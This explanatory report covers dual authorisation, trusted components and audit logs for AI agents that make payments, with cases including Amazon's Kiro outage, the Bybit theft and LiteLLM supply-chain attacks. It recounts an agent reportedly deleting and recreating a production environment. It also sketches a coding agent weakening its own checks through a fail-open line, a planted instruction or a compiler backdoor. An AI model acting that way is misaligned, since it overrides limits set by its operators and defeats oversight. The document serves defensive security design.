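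The best-known version of the rule governs the handling of nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls it the Two-Person Concept and requires "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Being alone there with a chance to tamper with a weapon counts as a violation, even if no tampering occurs.

Both people must hold a reliability certification, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. They must also step in to stop one. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. A company that copied these conditions would not pair two newly appointed managers or accept a second signature from a director who has never handled a supplier invoice.

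In American missile silos, distance helps enforce the rule. According to the article *Two-man rule*, a launch requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval. For payments, separate phones with separate signing keys serve the same purpose.

In civilian computing, the two-person rule is called dual authorisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve any command on a list the organisation chooses. It also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST has related controls for changing systems, deleting backups, wiping storage media and protecting audit records. But dual authorisation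 is optional and is not in any of the baselines, or standard selections of controls, in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems*.

Google calls its version multi-party authorisation. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, no employee acting alone should be able to affect user data without proper authorisation, whether the cause is malice, a hijacked account or access granted by mistake. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) reports that Google now offers business customers with several top-level administrators a similar check on actions such as switching off multi-factor login.

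Google recommends approving narrow commands instead of granting broad access where possible, because the second person then knows much better what they are authorising. On that advice, the two managers should approve one payment at a time rather than a whole session of the agent's work.

Meta's similarly named "Agents Rule of Two" concerns an agent's combined capabilities. It advises that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or data, and changing state or communicating externally.

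### Counting approvals for the invoice

Kodathala and colleagues designed their ASU gateway for one approver per action, so the policy service has to open two approval requests for the same payment. Each manager's phone signs a challenge with its own single-use number, but both challenges contain the same digest, *h*. The counting rule is short:

```
count an approval only if
    its signature covers h, the digest of this payment
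    its key belongs to a person on the list for payments above 25,000
    that person neither requested the payment nor operates the agent
    it has not expired
pay only if
    the counted approvals come from at least two different people
    and nobody asked to approve has refused
```

The executor has to count people rather than devices, because one manager may have registered both a phone and a tablet. It excludes the clerk who gave the agent the invoice, since otherwise only one other person would judge the clerk's request. It excludes the agent's operator for the same reason, because the operator can change the agent's instructions and make it request almost any payment. A careful company would also exclude whoever last changed the supplier's bank details.

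For a payment this large, the permit should include both signed approvals so that the executor can count them itself instead of relying on the policy service. That way, someone who steals the policy service's signing key still cannot release the money alone.

Separate devices protect against a hijacked phone only if an attacker cannot take over both in the same way. Google warns that multi-party authorisation in large organisations often has a weakness because everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. For its riskiest operations, Google therefore suggests that the person making a request also confirm it on a hardened phone. This protects against widespread compromise of the workstations but does not stop a dishonest employee, so Google recommends combining it with a second person's approval.

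The requester should not choose the approvers. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool for temporary access to cloud systems in which Alice sees a list of qualified colleagues and picks Bob. The tool then signs a token that names them both, includes Alice's justification and expires after some hours. Letting Alice choose is convenient, but she can always pick the colleague who asks the fewest questions, and a hijacked agent with the same choice would learn to do so. The policy service can prevent this by picking the approvers itself, at random or from a rota.

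It also matters what happens after a refusal. Suppose six managers are authorised and each independently misses a bad request 10% of the time. If the requester can keep asking until two of them agree, the chance of success is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 11%

This is slightly worse than having one approver. If the first refusal ends the request, the chance falls to 1%. A requester who thinks the refusal was a mistake can resubmit the payment, but the new card should show the earlier refusal.

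### Two signatures or one shared key

Engineers can also build the requirement into the signing key with a threshold signature. Software splits a private key *k* into shares so that any two managers can sign together but neither can sign alone. A common method uses a straight line. It picks a random slope *a* and gives manager number *i* the share

*f*(*i*) = *k* + *a*·*i* (mod *q*)

where *q* is a large prime number. Two points determine a line, so the first two shares give the key, *k* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) (mod *q*), while one share reveals nothing about it. The phones do not have to bring the shares together to sign. Each makes a partial signature, and software combines the two into one signature that verifies with one public key. FROST, a protocol that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, does this in two rounds of messages.

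| | Two separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the executor verifies | Two signatures, each with that manager's public key | One signature with one public key |
| Does the result identify the approvers? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who can exclude the requester? | The executor | Only the software that runs the signing |
| Replacing a manager | Change the list of keys | Give everyone new shares and destroy the old ones |
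| Equipment | Ordinary passkeys | Special signing software |

Separate signatures suit the invoice company better than a threshold signature. An auditor will want to know which managers approved the payment, and the set of people who must not approve it is different for every invoice. The executor cannot tell from a threshold signature whether the requester was one of the signers. A threshold signature is more useful when an outside system accepts only one signature, or for protecting the policy service's own key, where it doesn't matter which machines took part.

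### Absent managers and emergencies

The two approvals will rarely arrive together. If one manager signs at 9:00 and the other at 16:30, the first approval must still be valid at 16:30. An approval window of one working day gives managers time to sign around their meetings, and the permit issued after the second signature can still expire within minutes. If the first approval lapses before the second arrives, the first manager has to review the payment again.

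A deputy for an absent manager must meet the same conditions as the manager. The deputy cannot be the other approver, who would then have both votes. The executor can detect this because it counts people, but it cannot detect when a manager lends a phone and its passcode to an assistant. The company therefore needs enough deputies that no manager is tempted to do so.

Some emergencies cannot wait for a second person. The Air Force allows deviations from its rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to the security of a weapon, but war exercises do not qualify. NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response. Its controls also provide for emergency accounts that the system disables automatically after a set time.

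Google calls its emergency override a breakglass mechanism. Only the team responsible for keeping the service running should normally be able to use it. For Google's internal network, the override works only from specific rooms with extra physical security. Every use is closely monitored, and the responsible teams test it regularly so that it works when they need it.

A supplier invoice is rarely this kind of emergency. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, so an override that releases money quickly would be an attractive target. The manual procedure for outages should therefore still require two people, including at the bank. But one person should always be able to block a payment or suspend the agent, because requiring a second would give an attacker more time.

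### What the second approver adds

Let *p* be the probability that an approver misses a bad request. Let *r* be the correlation between the two approvers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same requests. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each approver's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two results is *r* times that. The probability that both miss is therefore

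*P* = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The next table applies this to three miss rates. The first, one bad request in ten, is assumed. The other two come from the previous section, where volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues missed 24.2% with the best screen and Anthropic's paid testers missed 86.4%.

| One approver misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
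| 10% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 24.2% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 24.2% |
| 86.4% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 86.4% |

A second careful approver removes nine tenths of the risk that remains after the first if their misses are unrelated, but less than half of it if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a second inattentive approver achieves little even if their misses are unrelated, so a company whose managers click through requests should fix that before it adds more approvers.

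Misses can be correlated even if the managers have no contact with each other. Suppose one fraud in ten is impossible to detect from the approval card, and every manager catches the other nine. Any two managers then miss the same 10%, so the correlation between their misses is 1. Entering a fraudster's account number in the supplier register is a fraud of this kind. To reduce this correlation, at least one manager has to look at something other than the card.

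The second approver also refuses some legitimate payments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 85.8% of legitimate requests with the best screen. If two such people judged independently and both had to approve, only 73.6% of legitimate requests would go through at the first attempt.

### How independent two people are

Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested whether a second person helps when people rely too heavily on an automated aid. Students performed simulated flight tasks, alone or in crews of two, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid failed to report and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about this bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not help them notice unreported problems. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2001) later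 found that the bias persisted in professional aircrews.

In the invoice example, the agent's explanation serves as the aid. If both managers believe from reading it that the supplier has confirmed its new account, the second signature adds no protection. This is another reason to leave the explanation off the card.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) reviewed research on the practice and found one randomised trial, in which errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, when two nurses checked. If each nurse alone misses one error in ten, that reduction would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7 in the formula above. This is only a rough illustration, because the trial did not measure how often a single nurse misses an error.

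Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of those found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. They concluded that there was too little evidence to call double-checking better than single-checking.

Part of the explanation may be that the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital, including 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check. The second nurse worked independently for only 1% of these doses. For over 90%, the first nurse had already given the second information about what to expect. Double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors when it was required.

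An approval system can enforce independence more easily than a hospital ward can. The policy service can send the card to both managers at the same time and hide each one's decision and comments until the other has decided. Otherwise the second manager sees that a colleague has approved and may treat the payment as settled.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), a paper about guards at nuclear sites, describes three ways extra protection can make a system less safe. A new component can introduce a failure that defeats the others, as when an additional guard is working for the attackers. People may also shirk when they know someone else is checking. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks, as the invoice company would if it raised the limit for automatic payments because "two people look at the big ones anyway".

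Rank can also undermine the second check. Google warns that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. It considers the system of little value if approvers can't say no. It suggests letting them refer a request to a security team after the fact, or independently auditing a share of all approvals. For the invoice, the company should avoid pairing a manager with their own boss.

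### When the approvers are models

A company might hope to save time by having two different language models approve payments. Most measurements suggest that their mistakes would overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often. More accurate models did too, even after the study adjusted for a shared developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. A company therefore cannot expect better models to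 remove the problem.

These studies measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. An approver can miss a bad request only by approving it, so the formula requires the correlation between models' errors, whether or not their wrong answers match. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that this correlation averages 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on another. If each model missed 10% of bad requests, two models would both miss 5.2% of them at the first correlation and 4.4% at the second, which is four to five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

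Adding more models helps less than these averages suggest. All the models were wrong on 3.3% of the first set of questions, while a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 0.11%. On the harder set, the figures were 3.0% and 0.5%. Questions that every model got wrong were rare, so these rates are uncertain, and according to the paper, this way of calculating the gap overstates it.

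Voting does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so letting any model veto a payment might catch more bad payments than a majority vote. It would also raise more false alarms, because each model would add its own.

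The fact that two models come from different vendors is weak evidence that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that vendors train on overlapping public data and test their models on the same benchmarks. It cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for groups of AI validators, assumes the correlation between related models may be high unless measurements justify a lower estimate. A company could measure this correlation by testing its chosen models on its own past invoices and known frauds.

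The information the models receive may matter more than the number of models. When Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models only the agent's description of the email with a hidden recipient, none refused it, and adding another model would probably not have helped.

A model and a person may overlap less in what they miss. Figures from Anthropic's study of paid testers imply that 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the model and the testers, close to the 100 expected if their misses were unrelated. But the testers missed so many that they added almost nothing to the model's refusals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a theory by Littlewood and Miller that checkers whose methods differ in well-chosen ways can share even fewer misses than independent checkers would. To apply this, one manager could start from the purchase order and delivery record while the other telephones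 the supplier about its account, as long as both also check the whole payment.

### An outage without a second approval

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes the newspaper's claim that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack recounts that the newspaper relied on four Amazon employees, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". According to the Financial Times, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require one.

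Amazon disputes this account. It blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

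The two accounts disagree about blame, but in both, one engineer's role was broad enough to cause the outage. Amazon has since added the missing safeguard, a two-person rule, by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If the engineer who started the agent could also act as the peer, the agent's changes would still have only one human reviewer.

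### A theft with every signature in place

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which had a rule of this kind. Its wallet released funds only after several people had signed the same transaction, each with their own key.

The signers reviewed transactions on a web page from a company called Safe. Investigators found that the attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code to behave differently for Bybit's wallet. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction sent to the signers' devices gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed this transaction in a technical form that was hard to compare with the page, and the signers approved it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

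The signatures were genuine and covered the exact transaction that ran. The signers all relied on the same altered page, so threshold signatures would not have helped, and each additional signer who trusted the page would have made the same mistake. The page pushed *p* close to 1, and at that level even independent approvers almost always all miss the error.

The same attack would work on the invoice company if both managers used the same approval page and someone tampered with it. The company can reduce this risk by giving the managers different displays. One could use the approval page while the other confirms the payment in the bank's own app, which shows the payee and amount the bank has received. The bank must support this second confirmation, and the second manager must compare the account number in the app with a trusted record.

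### Two people in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

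The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the systems the rule covers, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

The law's introductory text also makes the requirement less strict than the rule for the invoice. One of the two people may be the person operating the system, and a record of their separate verifications in the system's automatic logs can be enough. The word "separately" rules out a second person who only adds their name to a colleague's decision, but a log entry cannot prove that the second person looked at the faces.

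The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

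## What still has to be trusted

A log entry is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. The permit and signed approvals behind the 48,000 euro payment likewise depend on software, keys and lists that an intruder could take over. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the components whose compromise would defeat the safeguards.

Any design for agent security has to assume that an attacker does not control certain components. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lists its trusted components: the identity provider (which confirms who users and programs are), the policy service, the proxy, the signed policy, the approval service, the systems that manage keys, and the log. It assumes that an attacker may control the model, or another agent or tool server that the model works with, but nothing on this list.

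Muruaga's system tracks what an agent has done during a session and forbids certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or send email outside the company, but not both. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the model's own good behaviour couldn't affect the result. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, 75% of attempts to send money to the attacker succeeded without the system, and none succeeded with it. In separate runs with a simulated person granting approvals, the agent completed 58.8% of its banking tasks, down from 68.8%.

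The list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. On another benchmark, leaving one pair off the list let 39.9% of data thefts through. Muruaga also relies on other software to check arguments, so a changed account number in a permitted payment would pass.

All these results depend on the assumption about the infrastructure. In one test, the attacker signs a false grant of authority with the wrong key, and the system rejects the grant. An attacker with the right key would succeed, but the assumption excludes that case.

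### What an intruder could do with each component

The next table drops the assumption for one component at a time. For payments above 25,000 euros, the executor counts the signed approvals itself, as recommended under the two-person rule. Both managers use the same approval page.

| Component | What an intruder who controls it could do | Enough to steal the 48,000 euros in one payment? |
|---|---|---|
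| Identity provider | Log in as a clerk and request payments, or as an administrator and change settings | No, unless a login is enough to register new approvers' keys |
| Policy service | Permit payments of up to 25,000 euros that nobody approved | No, the executor looks for two approvals |
| Policy service's signing key | Forge the same permits on any computer | No, for the same reason |
| Proxy | Replace the account number before the managers see the payment, or show them a card for a different one | Yes, if they check nothing but the page |
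| One manager's device | Give one approval | No |
| Roster of approvers | Add two keys and approve whatever the agent requests, including a false invoice | Yes |
| Executor | Use the bank credential without a permit | Yes |
| Log | Hide a payment afterwards | No, but a theft may go unnoticed |

The roster needs as much protection as the bank credential, but companies can easily overlook it. It may just be a group in the company directory that any help-desk administrator can edit. In that case, whoever controls the identity provider also controls the roster, and the "no" in the first row becomes a "yes". The supplier register is also part of the trusted computing base, because a false account number there passes every check.

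### Two break-ins at one gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to language models and stores the keys to those models in one place. Like the payments proxy, it holds credentials that many other programs depend on. Attackers corrupted LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026.

In March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's release process, and PyPI quarantined the files after about 40 minutes. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its own software for security problems. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official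 container image were not affected, because the image installs fixed versions of its dependencies.

LiteLLM then tightened its procedures. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* describes moving the build stages into isolated environments. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the project began signing its container images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish releases.

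On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the maintainers' analysis of the cause:

1. On 27 May, somebody put a file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
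2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform. The platform proposed code changes using a token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository.
3. With the owner's token, the attacker ran build jobs that revealed the tokens of two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, the team relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release.
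5. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

On LiteLLM's incident page, the maintainers write that their pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It had about 49,000 downloads in under two hours, though that figure doesn't measure the number of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and that it tried to read the credentials in the gateway's database.

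The release formally had two people's approval, but one intruder held both tokens. The invoice company would be open to the same attack if a server stored tokens that could approve payments in the managers' names. Passkeys that stay on two separate phones are much harder for one intruder to collect.

An attacker may not need to corrupt a release. In 2026, LiteLLM also fixed a flaw that let attackers inject database commands into the code that verifies access keys. On some installations, another flaw let outsiders reach management functions without logging in. In March, the project found that the log of a safety check could contain customers' credentials in readable form.

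Keeping the credentials in a central proxy therefore makes it a main target for attackers. Spreading them among the agents would not obviously be safer, because the malware took secrets from whatever machine it ran on. With one proxy, the company at least has only one place to defend and one set of keys to replace.

### Protecting the keys

A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key and signs with it, but never reveals it. This stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who has taken over the policy service can still ask the module to sign false permits.

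Some modules can apply a rule before signing. The company could configure the module to sign permits above 25,000 euros only if they carry two valid signatures from keys on the roster. The module then needs a trustworthy copy of the roster, and the program that applies the rule becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the rule should be short.

Regular key rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody discovers the theft. During a rotation, the executor temporarily accepts both the old key and the new one. Permits for the invoice expire within minutes, so an hour of overlap is ample. The company still has to keep the old public key, because an auditor may need it years later to verify a receipt.

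After a known theft, the executor must immediately reject the stolen key, even on unexpired permits. Somebody should then try the revoked key and confirm that it fails. This test would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May, more than four months before the attacker used the key.

A thief can also sign a receipt with a key that the company has revoked and date it before the revocation. The signature still verifies, and it does not show when it was made. The company needs outside evidence of the signing time to tell the forgery from a genuine old receipt.

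### Changing the policy and the roster

Raising the two-approver threshold from 25,000 to 50,000 euros would let one manager release the invoice payment. The company should therefore require two people to approve a policy change, as it does for a large payment, and nobody should sign a change that raises their own limit. The policy service writes the new version in canonical form, both approvers sign its digest, and the executor accepts the version only with both signatures.

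The same procedure works for adding someone to the roster, but all existing approvers should also get a notice, and the new key should not work until the next day, so that they have time to object. One person should be able to remove an approver immediately, because a mistaken removal delays payments but loses no money.

Temporary exceptions need the same two signatures and an end date that the software enforces. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM relaxed its laptop rule so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day.

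Somebody also has to choose who may change the roster. Ultimately, a few people have to meet in person and register the first keys. The company can keep those keys offline and use them only to replace the people who manage the roster.

### Checking the proxy's own software

Code reviewers can find a harmful change in the source code, and a signature on the finished build lets the company detect later changes. LiteLLM's October release was compromised between those two stages, during the build. According to IT-Administrator, the hijacked pipeline built version 1.107.0 from a lookalike repository called "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", so the official source contains no malware.

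Customers who verified only the signature had no reason to suspect anything. The build records listed the false repository, so comparing the recorded source with the expected one could have caught the problem. A second machine could also build the official source independently and compare digests. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, and many projects' builds are not.

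LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack. In November it switched to keyless signing, in which each build uses a short-lived certificate instead of a stored key. Attackers can no longer steal a permanent key, but one who hijacks the pipeline could still get a valid signature for malicious software.

Waiting a week before installing new versions is an easier precaution. It would have kept out both malicious releases of LiteLLM, which disappeared from PyPI within hours. It would also have delayed the fix for the database flaw by a week, which is a reason to let two people approve urgent fixes sooner.

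### A log that shows tampering

If prevention fails, the company needs records to find out what happened, and intruders may delete them. Help Net Security reports that the LiteLLM attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release, leaving investigators with less evidence.

A hash-chained log makes such changes visible by including the hash of each entry in the next. The gateway that Kodathala built computes the hash of entry number *n* as

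*r*ₙ = SHA-256(*r*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entry *n*)

where *r*₀ is a fixed starting value. For the invoice, the log could contain three entries:

| *n* | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | payments-agent requested 48,000 euros for supplier S-118 | *r*₁ = SHA-256(*r*₀, 1, entry 1) |
| 2 | Two managers approved, and the policy service issued a permit | *r*₂ = SHA-256(*r*₁, 2, entry 2) |
| 3 | The executor paid 48,000 euros | *r*₃ = SHA-256(*r*₂, 3, entry 3) |

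An auditor starts from *r*₀, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

| What someone does to the log | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount in entry 1 | *r*₁ no longer matches |
| Changes the amount and recomputes *r*₁ | *r*₂ no longer matches, because it depends on the old *r*₁ |
| Removes entry 2 | The numbers jump from 1 to 3, and *r*₃ no longer matches |
| Removes entry 3 | Nothing |
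| Changes entry 1 and recomputes all three hashes | Nothing |
| Pays another supplier and never records it | Nothing |

Muruaga and Kodathala both acknowledge that a chain on its own has limits, because anyone who can write to the whole log can build a new chain that passes the check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes more generally that a company that runs the log within its own systems is still one of the parties an auditor has to trust.

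An outside witness closes part of this gap. Suppose the company sends *r*₃ to a timestamping service at 14:05, and the service signs the hash together with the time. If somebody later removes the payment or rewrites the chain, the log no longer produces the *r*₃ that the service signed. Storing the hash where nobody can overwrite it, or on a public blockchain, has a similar effect. Entries written since the last hash was sent remain unprotected, so the interval between hashes should be short. The timestamps also help an auditor reject backdated receipts.

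A dishonest company could keep two versions of the log, obtain valid timestamps for both, and show one to its auditor and the other to its bank. A timestamping service cannot prevent this, because it signs any hash it receives. *NovaFabric* (2026) has several independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it, so a second version would need their signatures too.

Witnesses do not help detect an event that was never logged, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves. If the company leaves out a forbidden payment, its signed entries and the witness's signature on them are the same as if the payment had never happened, so both still verify. In a test the paper cites, a hash chain kept by the agent's own software revealed none of 28 omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software revealed all of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which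 describes another hash-chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Muruaga's system records each action before allowing it and refuses the action if it cannot reach the log. The record is complete, as Muruaga claims, only for actions that pass through the gateway. A thief who uses a copied bank credential bypasses the gateway and leaves no entry. Because the system refuses actions it cannot log, an attacker who can overload the log can stop all payments.

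The best independent record of payments is the bank statement. An auditor who finds a payment on the statement with no matching receipt has found an omission, even if the chain looks intact. One such payment disproves the claim that every large payment had two approvals. To support that claim, the auditor needs statements for every account the agent could have reached.

Keeping a permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the full contents of each request and includes only their digest in the chain, so it can later erase the contents and still verify the chain.

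### When AI writes the safeguards

AI agents now write much of the software that companies run, which can include the software meant to restrict them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure covers the company's code in general, so it doesn't show how much of its safeguard code Claude wrote. In the same month, LiteLLM published a post about building a background agent to cover "30% of our backlog", which is a share of waiting tasks, not code.

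Suppose the payments company asks a coding agent to make its proxy more reliable. The agent adds a line that returns "allow" when the policy service takes too long to answer. The change removes an error and passes every ordinary test, but the proxy now fails open, which an attacker can exploit. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have followed an instruction planted in a bug report. If the same model also runs the payments agent, it could weaken the check on its own actions.

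The company can start by letting the coding agent propose changes but not merge them, edit the build system or approve a release. LiteLLM's platform lacked this limit because the token it used to propose changes also carried the owner's rights. A human attacker exploited this, but a hijacked coding agent with access to the token could have done the same.

Two people should then read every change to the proxy, the policy service and the executor. This is feasible only if the code is short. One reviewer, reading an assumed 200 lines an hour, would need 28 hours for the 5,600 lines of Kodathala and colleagues' gateway. Muruaga's reference software has 2,500 lines, plus 3,000 lines of tests. Neither count includes the operating system or the libraries the software depends on. An agent can also propose changes faster than people can read them, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless changes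 will tire, as payment approvers do.

A second model can read every line without tiring, but it is likely to share some of the first model's errors (see The two-person rule), so it should be able to block changes but not approve them.

Tests and proofs offer a check that depends less on who wrote the code. People can write tests from the executor's rules before the agent starts, including one that confirms no payment goes out if the policy service never responds. The agent must not be able to edit these tests. For the most important rules, the agent can also supply a mathematical proof that the code follows them, which a small checking program can verify. The proof is equally trustworthy whether a person or an AI wrote it, but people still have to read the statement it proves and trust the checker. Few designs have machine-checked proofs yet, and Muruaga's theorems, for example, have none.

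A program can be unsafe even if its source code is perfect. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) that added a back door to the login program. It also added the code that did this to new versions of itself, so neither program's source code showed the change. A coding agent that maintained the company's build tools could do the same to the proxy. Building the proxy with a second, unrelated set of tools would make the back door harder to hide, but only if the agent maintains neither set.

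A daily limit at the bank does not depend on any of this software. It caps what a flaw in the proxy can cost each day, as long as the agents cannot reach any credential that can raise the limit.
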